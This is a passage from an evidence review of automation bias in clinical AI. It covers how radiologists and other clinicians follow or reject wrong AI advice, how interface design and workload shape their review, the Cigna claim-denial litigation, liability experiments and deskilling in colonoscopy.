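Experience protected radiologists less well in Dratsch's experiment, where even the very experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time after wrong advice. They were less likely than the inexperienced group to follow a suggestion that was too high, but five readers are too few to estimate the size of the difference. Expertise can also make readers hold on to their first impressions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study whose researchers thought expertise could both safeguard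 readers and anchor how they worked with a language model.

Another factor is how hard the output is to check. Liu and colleagues cite research that links automation bias to "verification complexity", with people deferring to an output more often when it takes more work to confirm independently. Checking a scan usually takes less work than finding out what a drafted message has left out. This could help explain why reviewers did so much better with knee scans than with messages, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

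The frequency of errors is harder to interpret. Advice was wrong in half the cases for one group in Qazi's trial, in 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch's, in 22% of Biro's messages and in 9% of the knee readings. A good clinical tool might be wrong less often than any of these. Reviewers would then have fewer errors to catch, but they might become more likely to miss each one.

Suppose two AI tools each read 1,000 scans. The first gets 200 wrong and its reviewers let half of those errors through, so 100 reach patients. The second gets 20 wrong and its reviewers, who almost never see a mistake, let 80% through, so 16 reach patients. Fewer errors reach patients with the second tool, even though its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. An experiment with many wrong suggestions can therefore exaggerate the number of patients at risk while understating how easily a reviewer would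 miss a rare error. The studies here cannot show whether this happens, because none of them varied the error rate while keeping the cases and reviewers the same.

### Evidence against a large effect

Clinicians may behave differently when they treat real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of automation bias in a randomised trial of 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The rest saw the specialist without using it.

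Tao and colleagues compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot with their notes on patients who had not. If the specialists had copied the chatbot's conclusions, the two sets of notes should have differed. The researchers tried to classify the notes by group and did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of how well a classifier identifies members of a group) of 0.57. They also found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

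The result is evidence that specialists did not copy the chatbot's reports wholesale. Reviewers rated those reports as more complete and relevant than the specialists' notes, so copying would probably have made the notes noticeably fuller. But the trial's design made copying difficult, because specialists saw the report only on the patient's phone. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading it.

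The result is weaker evidence about automation bias. A specialist who followed the chatbot without thinking would have written much the same diagnosis as one who worked it out alone, except when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers did not insert errors or analyse the chatbot's mistakes separately, so a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few misled specialists. Roughly a quarter or more of the specialists' entries were also missing from the comparison of reports with notes. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, which suggests that the chatbot had some influence on their thinking.

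Trials that measure patients' results are more reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced reading workload by 44%.

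MASAI also tracked cancers that appeared between screening rounds. If radiologists had routinely overlooked cancers because the AI gave them a low score, more of these cancers should have appeared. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the trial found no sign of a large increase. Some radiologists may still have followed wrong advice, since better detection elsewhere could have outweighed the harm. The result suggests that a well-organised screening programme can benefit from AI even if some automation bias remains.

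Sánchez classes the benefit of AI in screening as demonstrated in the settings studied, but treats the evidence of harm from reliance on AI as a "signal", because it comes from single studies or designs with important limits. That seems a fair reading of the size of the effect. However, the screening trials don't show that reviewers are reliable, because they did not measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

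Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access evidently failed to use much of what it got right. Urging them to be more sceptical could have made their diagnoses worse.

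## How the way an output is presented changes the review

A hospital or supplier can change how the screen presents an output instead of urging clinicians to be more sceptical. The CT tool's flag can appear before or after the radiologist reads the scan, as an instruction or an observation, and with or without a reason. A presentation effect occurs when such a change alters her decision even though the content of the output stays the same.

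A change in presentation can lead reviewers to catch more errors without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the tool raises 100 flags, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the radiologist rejects three of the wrong flags and two of the right ones. If she rejects six wrong flags and still two right ones with a new screen, the screen has helped her tell them apart. If she rejects six wrong flags and ten right ones, she has only become more cautious. An experiment that counted only rejections of wrong flags could not distinguish these two results.

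### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers anchor less on an AI's results if they answer before seeing them. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the results and could change their answers.

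When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Answering first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. These differences are small, and with 19 participants some may be due to chance.

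The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers. That is equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. Answering first may have kept them from anchoring on the AI but led them to anchor on their own first answer. That is worse than anchoring on the AI when the AI is the more accurate reader, and here it was right on 94% of findings.

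The order hardly mattered for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when they saw the flag from the start and 65% when they gave their own answer before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more careful with serious findings, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

In the same experiment, the AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle appeared next to any finding that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this line and 48% of those just above it, although the scores were almost the same. Part of this gap reflects real differences between the findings, because radiologists who answered before seeing the results, and seldom revised their answers, also reported more of the findings above the line (40% against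 25%). The triangle itself may explain the remaining gap of about 13 percentage points.

### An instruction or an observation

Software can recommend an action to a reviewer or only report what it has detected. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in an online experiment with 438 clinicians. Most had advice from a language model, and a baseline group had none. Each clinician read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, and deliberately biased one version of the model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

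Clinicians without AI advice showed no sign of this bias, but those who read that the biased model "thinks you should call for police help" did. Their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. Among other clinicians, who read that the same model had "flagged this call for risk of violence", the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither clearly different from 1 (equal treatment).

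The softer wording kept the model's bias out of clinicians' decisions, but it also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. An instruction from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For the biased model, the figures were 2.82 and 0.87. This fall was larger, though the uncertainty ranges for the two models' flags overlap. The flag might have left clinicians free to recognise bad advice, but Adam and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the biased model produced more recommendations to call the police, which clinicians may have found unreasonable.

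The study measured whether clinicians treated groups of men equally and did not score whether each decision was right, so it cannot show that flags made decisions more accurate. The two versions also differed in more than their wording, because the software recommended medical help in one and displayed no flag in the other.

Even so, the result gives some support to the FDA's distinction between software that offers information and software that issues a directive. But *Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for decisions made with AI, argues that descriptive systems can also favour certain goals and values. For example, a flag for violence directs the clinician's attention to the danger the man poses to others and away from any danger he may be in.

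### A box on the image and a record in the file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) varied two other features while keeping the AI's results identical. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results that appeared to come from an AI program. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong by labeling four X-rays with cancer as normal and eight normal X-rays as abnormal.

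Before each of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists whether the hospital would keep the AI's results or delete them. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the result was "abnormal". The table gives the error rates on the 12 X-rays for which the AI's result was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed | Normal X-rays sent for follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
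| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box reduced the share of cancers missed from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the AI had called these cancers normal and so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. The radiologists also recognised more of the cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so the box may have helped them tell the AI's correct results from its incorrect ones.

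Practice could explain the same pattern, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The analysis also covered only five radiologists and four missed cancers, or 20 readings per session, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings.

The comparison between keeping and deleting results is fairer, because the order of those two sessions varied. When the radiologists believed the results would be kept, they sent more normal X-rays for follow-up (86.0% against 80.5%). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel safer agreeing with an AI if their disagreement would be on record. The follow-up gap is only about two readings out of 40, but it might be wider in a hospital, where a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI could face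 a lawsuit.

This creates a problem for a hospital that keeps AI outputs so it can reconstruct its reviews. Two readings are too little evidence to justify deleting them. Keeping the outputs outside the patient's file might reduce the pressure to agree with the AI, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test this.

### Reasons shown with the answer

The FDA's disclosure recommendations assume that clinicians can judge advice better when they know its basis. Image-analysis software often supplies a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased models made clinicians less accurate, also tested whether heatmaps could reduce this effect. In their study, 457 hospital clinicians looked at chest X-rays and case notes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was.

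The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs. Clinicians who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

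The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), but a modest benefit is also possible. Heatmaps may fail because they show which areas influenced a model's output but leave the clinician to work out what that means. In this case, the clinician would have to realise that the model was estimating the patient's age.

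The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of brain MRI scans in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced each prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Some studies of explanations cannot show whether explanations help reviewers reject wrong advice. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people agree more often will raise accuracy, even if it would also make them accept wrong advice.

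Language models can produce explanations in words, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

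Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. But the format also affected GPT-4's accuracy. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right in 65%. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore come from GPT-4's more accurate answers.

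The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On those cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. Radiologists who saw it scored 94.0%, and those who saw the list scored 95.8%. Spitzer and colleagues object that this restriction removes the cases where the AI's support made the most difference. Another of their analyses, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, still favoured the reasoning.

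Step-by-step reasoning evidently did little to help the radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time after step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time after a single diagnosis. They also didn't seem to check the steps closely. When the diagnosis was right, they adopted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was wrong.

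Radiologists did worst with the list, adopting a wrong first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. These percentages should be read with some caution because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot.

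### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A reviewer who knows that a tool is sometimes wrong still doesn't know which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested a warning specific to each case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

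One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages all six cases, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The physicians saw both cues together, so some of the gain may have come from the benchmark accuracy rather than the traffic light.

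According to the registration entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange otherwise.

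An aid of this kind fails when the rating models share the error. Suppose ChatGPT fails to account for a rare side effect because medical texts seldom mention it. Other models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake, so the average rating stays high and the physician sees an orange or even a green light next to a wrong recommendation. She has more reason to accept it than she would with no light.

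The trial made shared errors less likely than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors and the rating models were judging mistakes that none of them had made. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three raters was the same model version that wrote the recommendations. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

The traffic light still looks more promising than the confidence level in the knee study, which came from the tool itself and did not stop clinicians from following doubtful advice. The traffic light may have helped because it drew on other models and so gave the physician information that the original output did not contain, which is more than a change in presentation.

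### Making the reviewer answer or wait

Software can also make it harder to accept an output without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

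When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time. The designs that demanded effort reduced this to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Participants using these designs still did worse than people without any AI, who found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a short wait.

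Accuracy across all the meals barely changed, at 57% with the demanding designs and 56% without them. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The demanding designs therefore made people more reluctant to accept good suggestions as well as bad ones. But accuracy rose much more when the AI was wrong than it fell when the AI was right, so people's judgement also seems to have improved.

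Participants were less accepting of the demanding designs, which they found more complex, and the people who liked and trusted a system least tended to do best when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred could end up with the one that protects patients least. The demanding designs can also add considerable time. If a radiologist had to wait 30 seconds for each of 60 flags, she would lose half an hour unless she could read the scans while she waited.

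The veterinary experiment is the closest test of answering first among clinical experts, and answering first did not clearly take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual times varied widely. But the radiologists who answered first rated the AI as less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, so the AI was less effective at prompting a second look. Spitzer and colleagues cite research with a similar implication, in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

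Requiring effort only for doubtful outputs would burden reviewers less. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases than when they tried to check every test. But this approach depends on the software identifying which of its outputs are doubtful. If the CT tool marks a harmless calcification as blood with high confidence, the radiologist would see the flag immediately and would not be asked for her own answer.

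### Better judgement or a different level of caution

A warning tied to the individual case seems most likely to help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones, because it gives them new information about that output. Requiring effort from laypeople also improved their judgement. The box may have helped radiologists, unless they improved only through practice. Each of these claims rests on a single experiment, and none is strong enough for a hospital to rely on without running its own test.

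Most of the other changes seem to alter the AI's influence on reviewers whether it is right or wrong. Having experts answer before seeing the AI's output reduced that influence, and so did replacing an instruction with a flag. Keeping a record of the AI's result seems to push radiologists towards agreement, and there is no evidence yet that step-by-step reasoning helps them reject a wrong diagnosis. A hospital might still want the AI to have less influence, for example if a false flag could send a patient to surgery, but its reviewers would probably also follow less of the AI's correct advice.

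A regulator or hospital that approves a model on its accuracy alone hasn't tested how the presentation of its output affects reviewers. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI gave the same results in every session, so its accuracy score would have been the same each time. But radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0% of the cancers it called normal, depending on the session. A test of what happens to patients has to include reviewers using the screen they will have at work, on cases where the output is right and cases where it is wrong.

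The supplier would also have to repeat the test when the screen changes. Suppose it lowered the threshold for the red triangle in the veterinary software from 60% to 55%. The model and its confidence scores would stay the same, but radiologists would probably report more of the findings scored between 55% and 60%, including some that were not there.

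## Whether the reviewer has the time, authority and reason to disagree

A radiologist who recognises that the software has flagged a scan wrongly may still accept the flag. She may have forty more scans to read before her shift ends, or need a superior's consent to reject a flag. She may also expect more trouble for wrongly rejecting a flag than for wrongly accepting one. A test of the software would not reveal these problems, because they come from how the hospital organises her work.

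### Minutes needed and minutes available

If *n* outputs arrive in a shift and each takes *t* minutes to check properly, reviewers need *n* × *t* minutes. If the hospital gives them less, they have to skip or shorten some checks, however conscientious they are.

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 162 clinicians at Stanford Health Care, where GPT-4 began drafting replies in the summer of 2023. The ten gastroenterology nurses handled an average of 247 replies each in five weeks, or about ten per working day. Before the drafts were introduced, each reply took them about eight minutes from opening the message to sending the answer. At that rate, ten replies took roughly 80 minutes a day.

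Suppose a manager expects the drafts to cut the time for ten replies to 30 minutes, or three minutes each. Even with drafts, the nurses spent an average of three minutes reading before they began to reply, so the manager's plan would leave them no time to correct anything.

The result depends heavily on who does the reviewing. Primary care physicians in the same study handled about four replies per working day, which took them roughly 15 minutes in total. A hospital therefore has to do this calculation for each group of reviewers, using the time a proper check takes, which may be longer than staff currently spend.

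### Medication alerts

Medication alerts show how clinicians respond to a large volume of warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn her about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. She can override the warning. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, but they have given researchers decades of data on how clinicians treat automated advice.

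In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. This could mean that clinicians ignore good warnings or that the software produces too many useless ones.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues judged whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Clinicians overrode about 78% of the alerts on kidney function and 77% of those on allergies. The researchers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. The override rates alone would not have shown that clinicians were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts but usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts.

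Useless alerts may also make useful ones less effective. A doctor who has dismissed nine pointless allergy warnings has some reason to expect the tenth to be pointless too, even if it is about the patient's kidneys. Removing the worst alerts might then protect patients better than telling doctors to read every alert carefully.

An overloaded clinician will tend to take whichever option lets her continue working, which usually means overriding a medication alert but accepting a drafted reply or a CT flag. The same lack of time can therefore produce a very high override rate for one tool and a very low one for another.

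### Insurance claims reviewed in seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system allowed doctors to reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

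According to an extract in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. If he worked on nothing else for 160 hours that month, he had 9.6 seconds per claim, too little time to read the files however diligent he was. Even one minute per claim would have taken 1,000 hours.

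Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said PxDx speeds up payments for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments and is not powered by AI. It also said that the review takes place after patients have received their treatment, and that most pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. In court, it called ProPublica's article misleading and inflammatory.

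Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may not need the patient's file to reject the claim. But then the doctor's approval adds little to the software's match, and an insurer should not present it as a medical review. If the decision does depend on the patient, 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to make it properly.

Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, the court ruled that three of them could not sue over its PxDx algorithm because Cigna had not used it to deny their claims, but it let other parts of the case continue. Cigna's plan required a medical director to make the decision, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because doctors controlled PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director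 pushes the button". The ruling decided only which allegations could proceed, so it did not establish that they were true.

The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August dismissed one plaintiff and left two. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed a 29 October deadline for requesting class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A related class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

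### What a drafted reply saves

Hospitals often adopt AI drafts to save clinicians time, but a draft saves time only if checking and correcting it is faster than writing a reply. Clinicians in the Stanford study spent an average of 147 seconds writing each reply before they had drafts. If a hospital counts on saving two minutes per reply, clinicians have 27 seconds to check and correct each draft. They can save that much time only by trusting the draft, so expecting them to do so works against oversight.

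In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing draft replies to patients need. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, used most of them to train models, and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. For each message, an AI model compared the draft with a clinician's own reply. Anything found only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and anything found only in the draft as a deletion.

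In a test on 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial setup used Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of each draft matched her reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into one score and estimated that such drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by about a quarter.

Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* states that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing, but the study did not time anyone. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, suggests that editing may take longer than writing if a doctor has to change 75% of a message. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if she had to edit less than 30% of it. By that standard, a doctor who wanted to turn one of Gemini's drafts into her own reply might well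 lose time.

A doctor reviewing a drafted reply might not want to change it. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was only 24%. Doctors evidently write different replies to the same message, so a draft can differ from what a doctor would write without being wrong. A busy doctor would probably leave in many sentences that she would not have written herself, which makes the draft quicker to use but can also leave errors in.

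Omissions are the harder errors to catch. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply about adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who only corrected the sentences in the draft would not have asked that question. In the study, 2% of drafts from the smaller models without special adaptation included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

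Stanford's experience suggests that clinicians do not automatically accept drafts. On average, they started from the draft in only 20% of replies where one was available. The rate was 15% among primary care physicians and 44% among their clinical pharmacists. Reply times did not change significantly, although clinicians who answered surveys reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. At UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians spent longer reading messages when they had drafts, sent longer replies and saved no time writing them.

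A 20% rate of draft use can be a sign of real review, though a hospital might see it as a failed rollout. A clinician who reads a draft, finds it unsuitable and writes her own reply has done what oversight requires. The Stanford data cannot show how often this happened, because the researchers counted clicks on "start with draft", and a clinician who never looked at the draft was recorded the same way as one who read and rejected it. The clicks also don't show how much of a draft the clinician kept. A manager who set a target for draft use would discourage careful clinicians from rejecting drafts, and still would not know whether clinicians were reviewing them.

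### Who may disagree, and at what cost

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers the necessary authority, but a reviewer can have authority over individual outputs without having authority over the tool. A radiologist, for example, may be free to reject any flag but have no power to switch the tool off. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers for this reason. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

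These layers protect patients only if they are connected. Suppose the tool keeps mistaking surgical clips for blood, and the radiologist rejects five such flags in a week. She has protected five patients, but the tool will make the same mistake on her colleague's shift. Her reports have to reach someone with the authority to suspend the tool for patients with clips. If nobody responds, she may reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

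Reviewers can also have formal authority without being able to use it. The European Union's TechDispatch briefing describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the rules would have missed these obstacles.

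Productivity targets can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. Suppose a radiologist needs ten seconds to accept a flag and two minutes to reject one, because she must write a justification and call the surgeons. If six of her 60 flags are false, rejecting them takes 11 minutes longer than accepting them. A colleague who accepts all 60 finishes earlier and looks more productive. The department could remove much of this disincentive by making rejection quicker and counting the time spent on it as part of her work.

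TechDispatch notes that people may also avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A radiologist who accepts a mistaken flag can say that she followed the tool, but if she rejects a correct one, she is on record as having overruled it.

### Blame without control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to such a reviewer after an accident. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what it did, and this protects the system's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is an Air France crash in which the pilots suddenly had to take over in an emergency, a role she argues people perform badly.

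A hospital can create a moral crumple zone by requiring a radiologist to sign off more flags than she has time to check. When a flag she signed off harms a patient, the supplier and the hospital can both point to her signature, so neither has much reason to fix the tool or the workload. A radiologist still bears some responsibility if she had the time, images and authority to reject the flag, because she then had real control over the outcome.

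Experiments with mock jurors show how laypeople might assign blame. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment on kept and deleted AI results, and his colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

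| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when AI had found the bleed, even though she made the same mistake every time. They were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that records its tool's error rates might therefore help its radiologists in court.

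Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, in which AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand. An initial reading without the flag may also reduce anchoring, as the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested, but reading twice takes time that a busy department may not have.

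Both experiments measured the legal risk of disagreeing with AI and being wrong. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false flag rarely faces a lawsuit, so these cases do not include her correct rejections. Participants read short descriptions of a lawsuit instead of sitting through a trial, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real outcomes.

In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced a lower risk of liability, but those who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. In some legal systems, court-appointed experts rather than juries judge the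 case (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*), and these results may not apply there.

Fear of liability could change decisions even if real juries are more forgiving, because the radiologist must decide before she knows how a court would rule. Suppose she is 95% sure that a flag is false. If she accepts it, the patient has another scan and nobody blames her. If she rejects it, there is a 5% chance that she has missed a bleed the tool found. She might accept 19 false flags to avoid one wrong rejection. Nineteen extra scans may be justified to catch one possible brain bleed, but the hospital should make that choice on medical grounds. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns that this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests.

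### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise an error, and she may lose that skill if the tool does most of the work. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, observing that operators who only monitor a process get little practice in controlling it. A radiologist who rarely searches a scan without the tool's marks may become worse at finding the bleeds the tool misses.

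The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before the tool's introduction and 22.4% of those from the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

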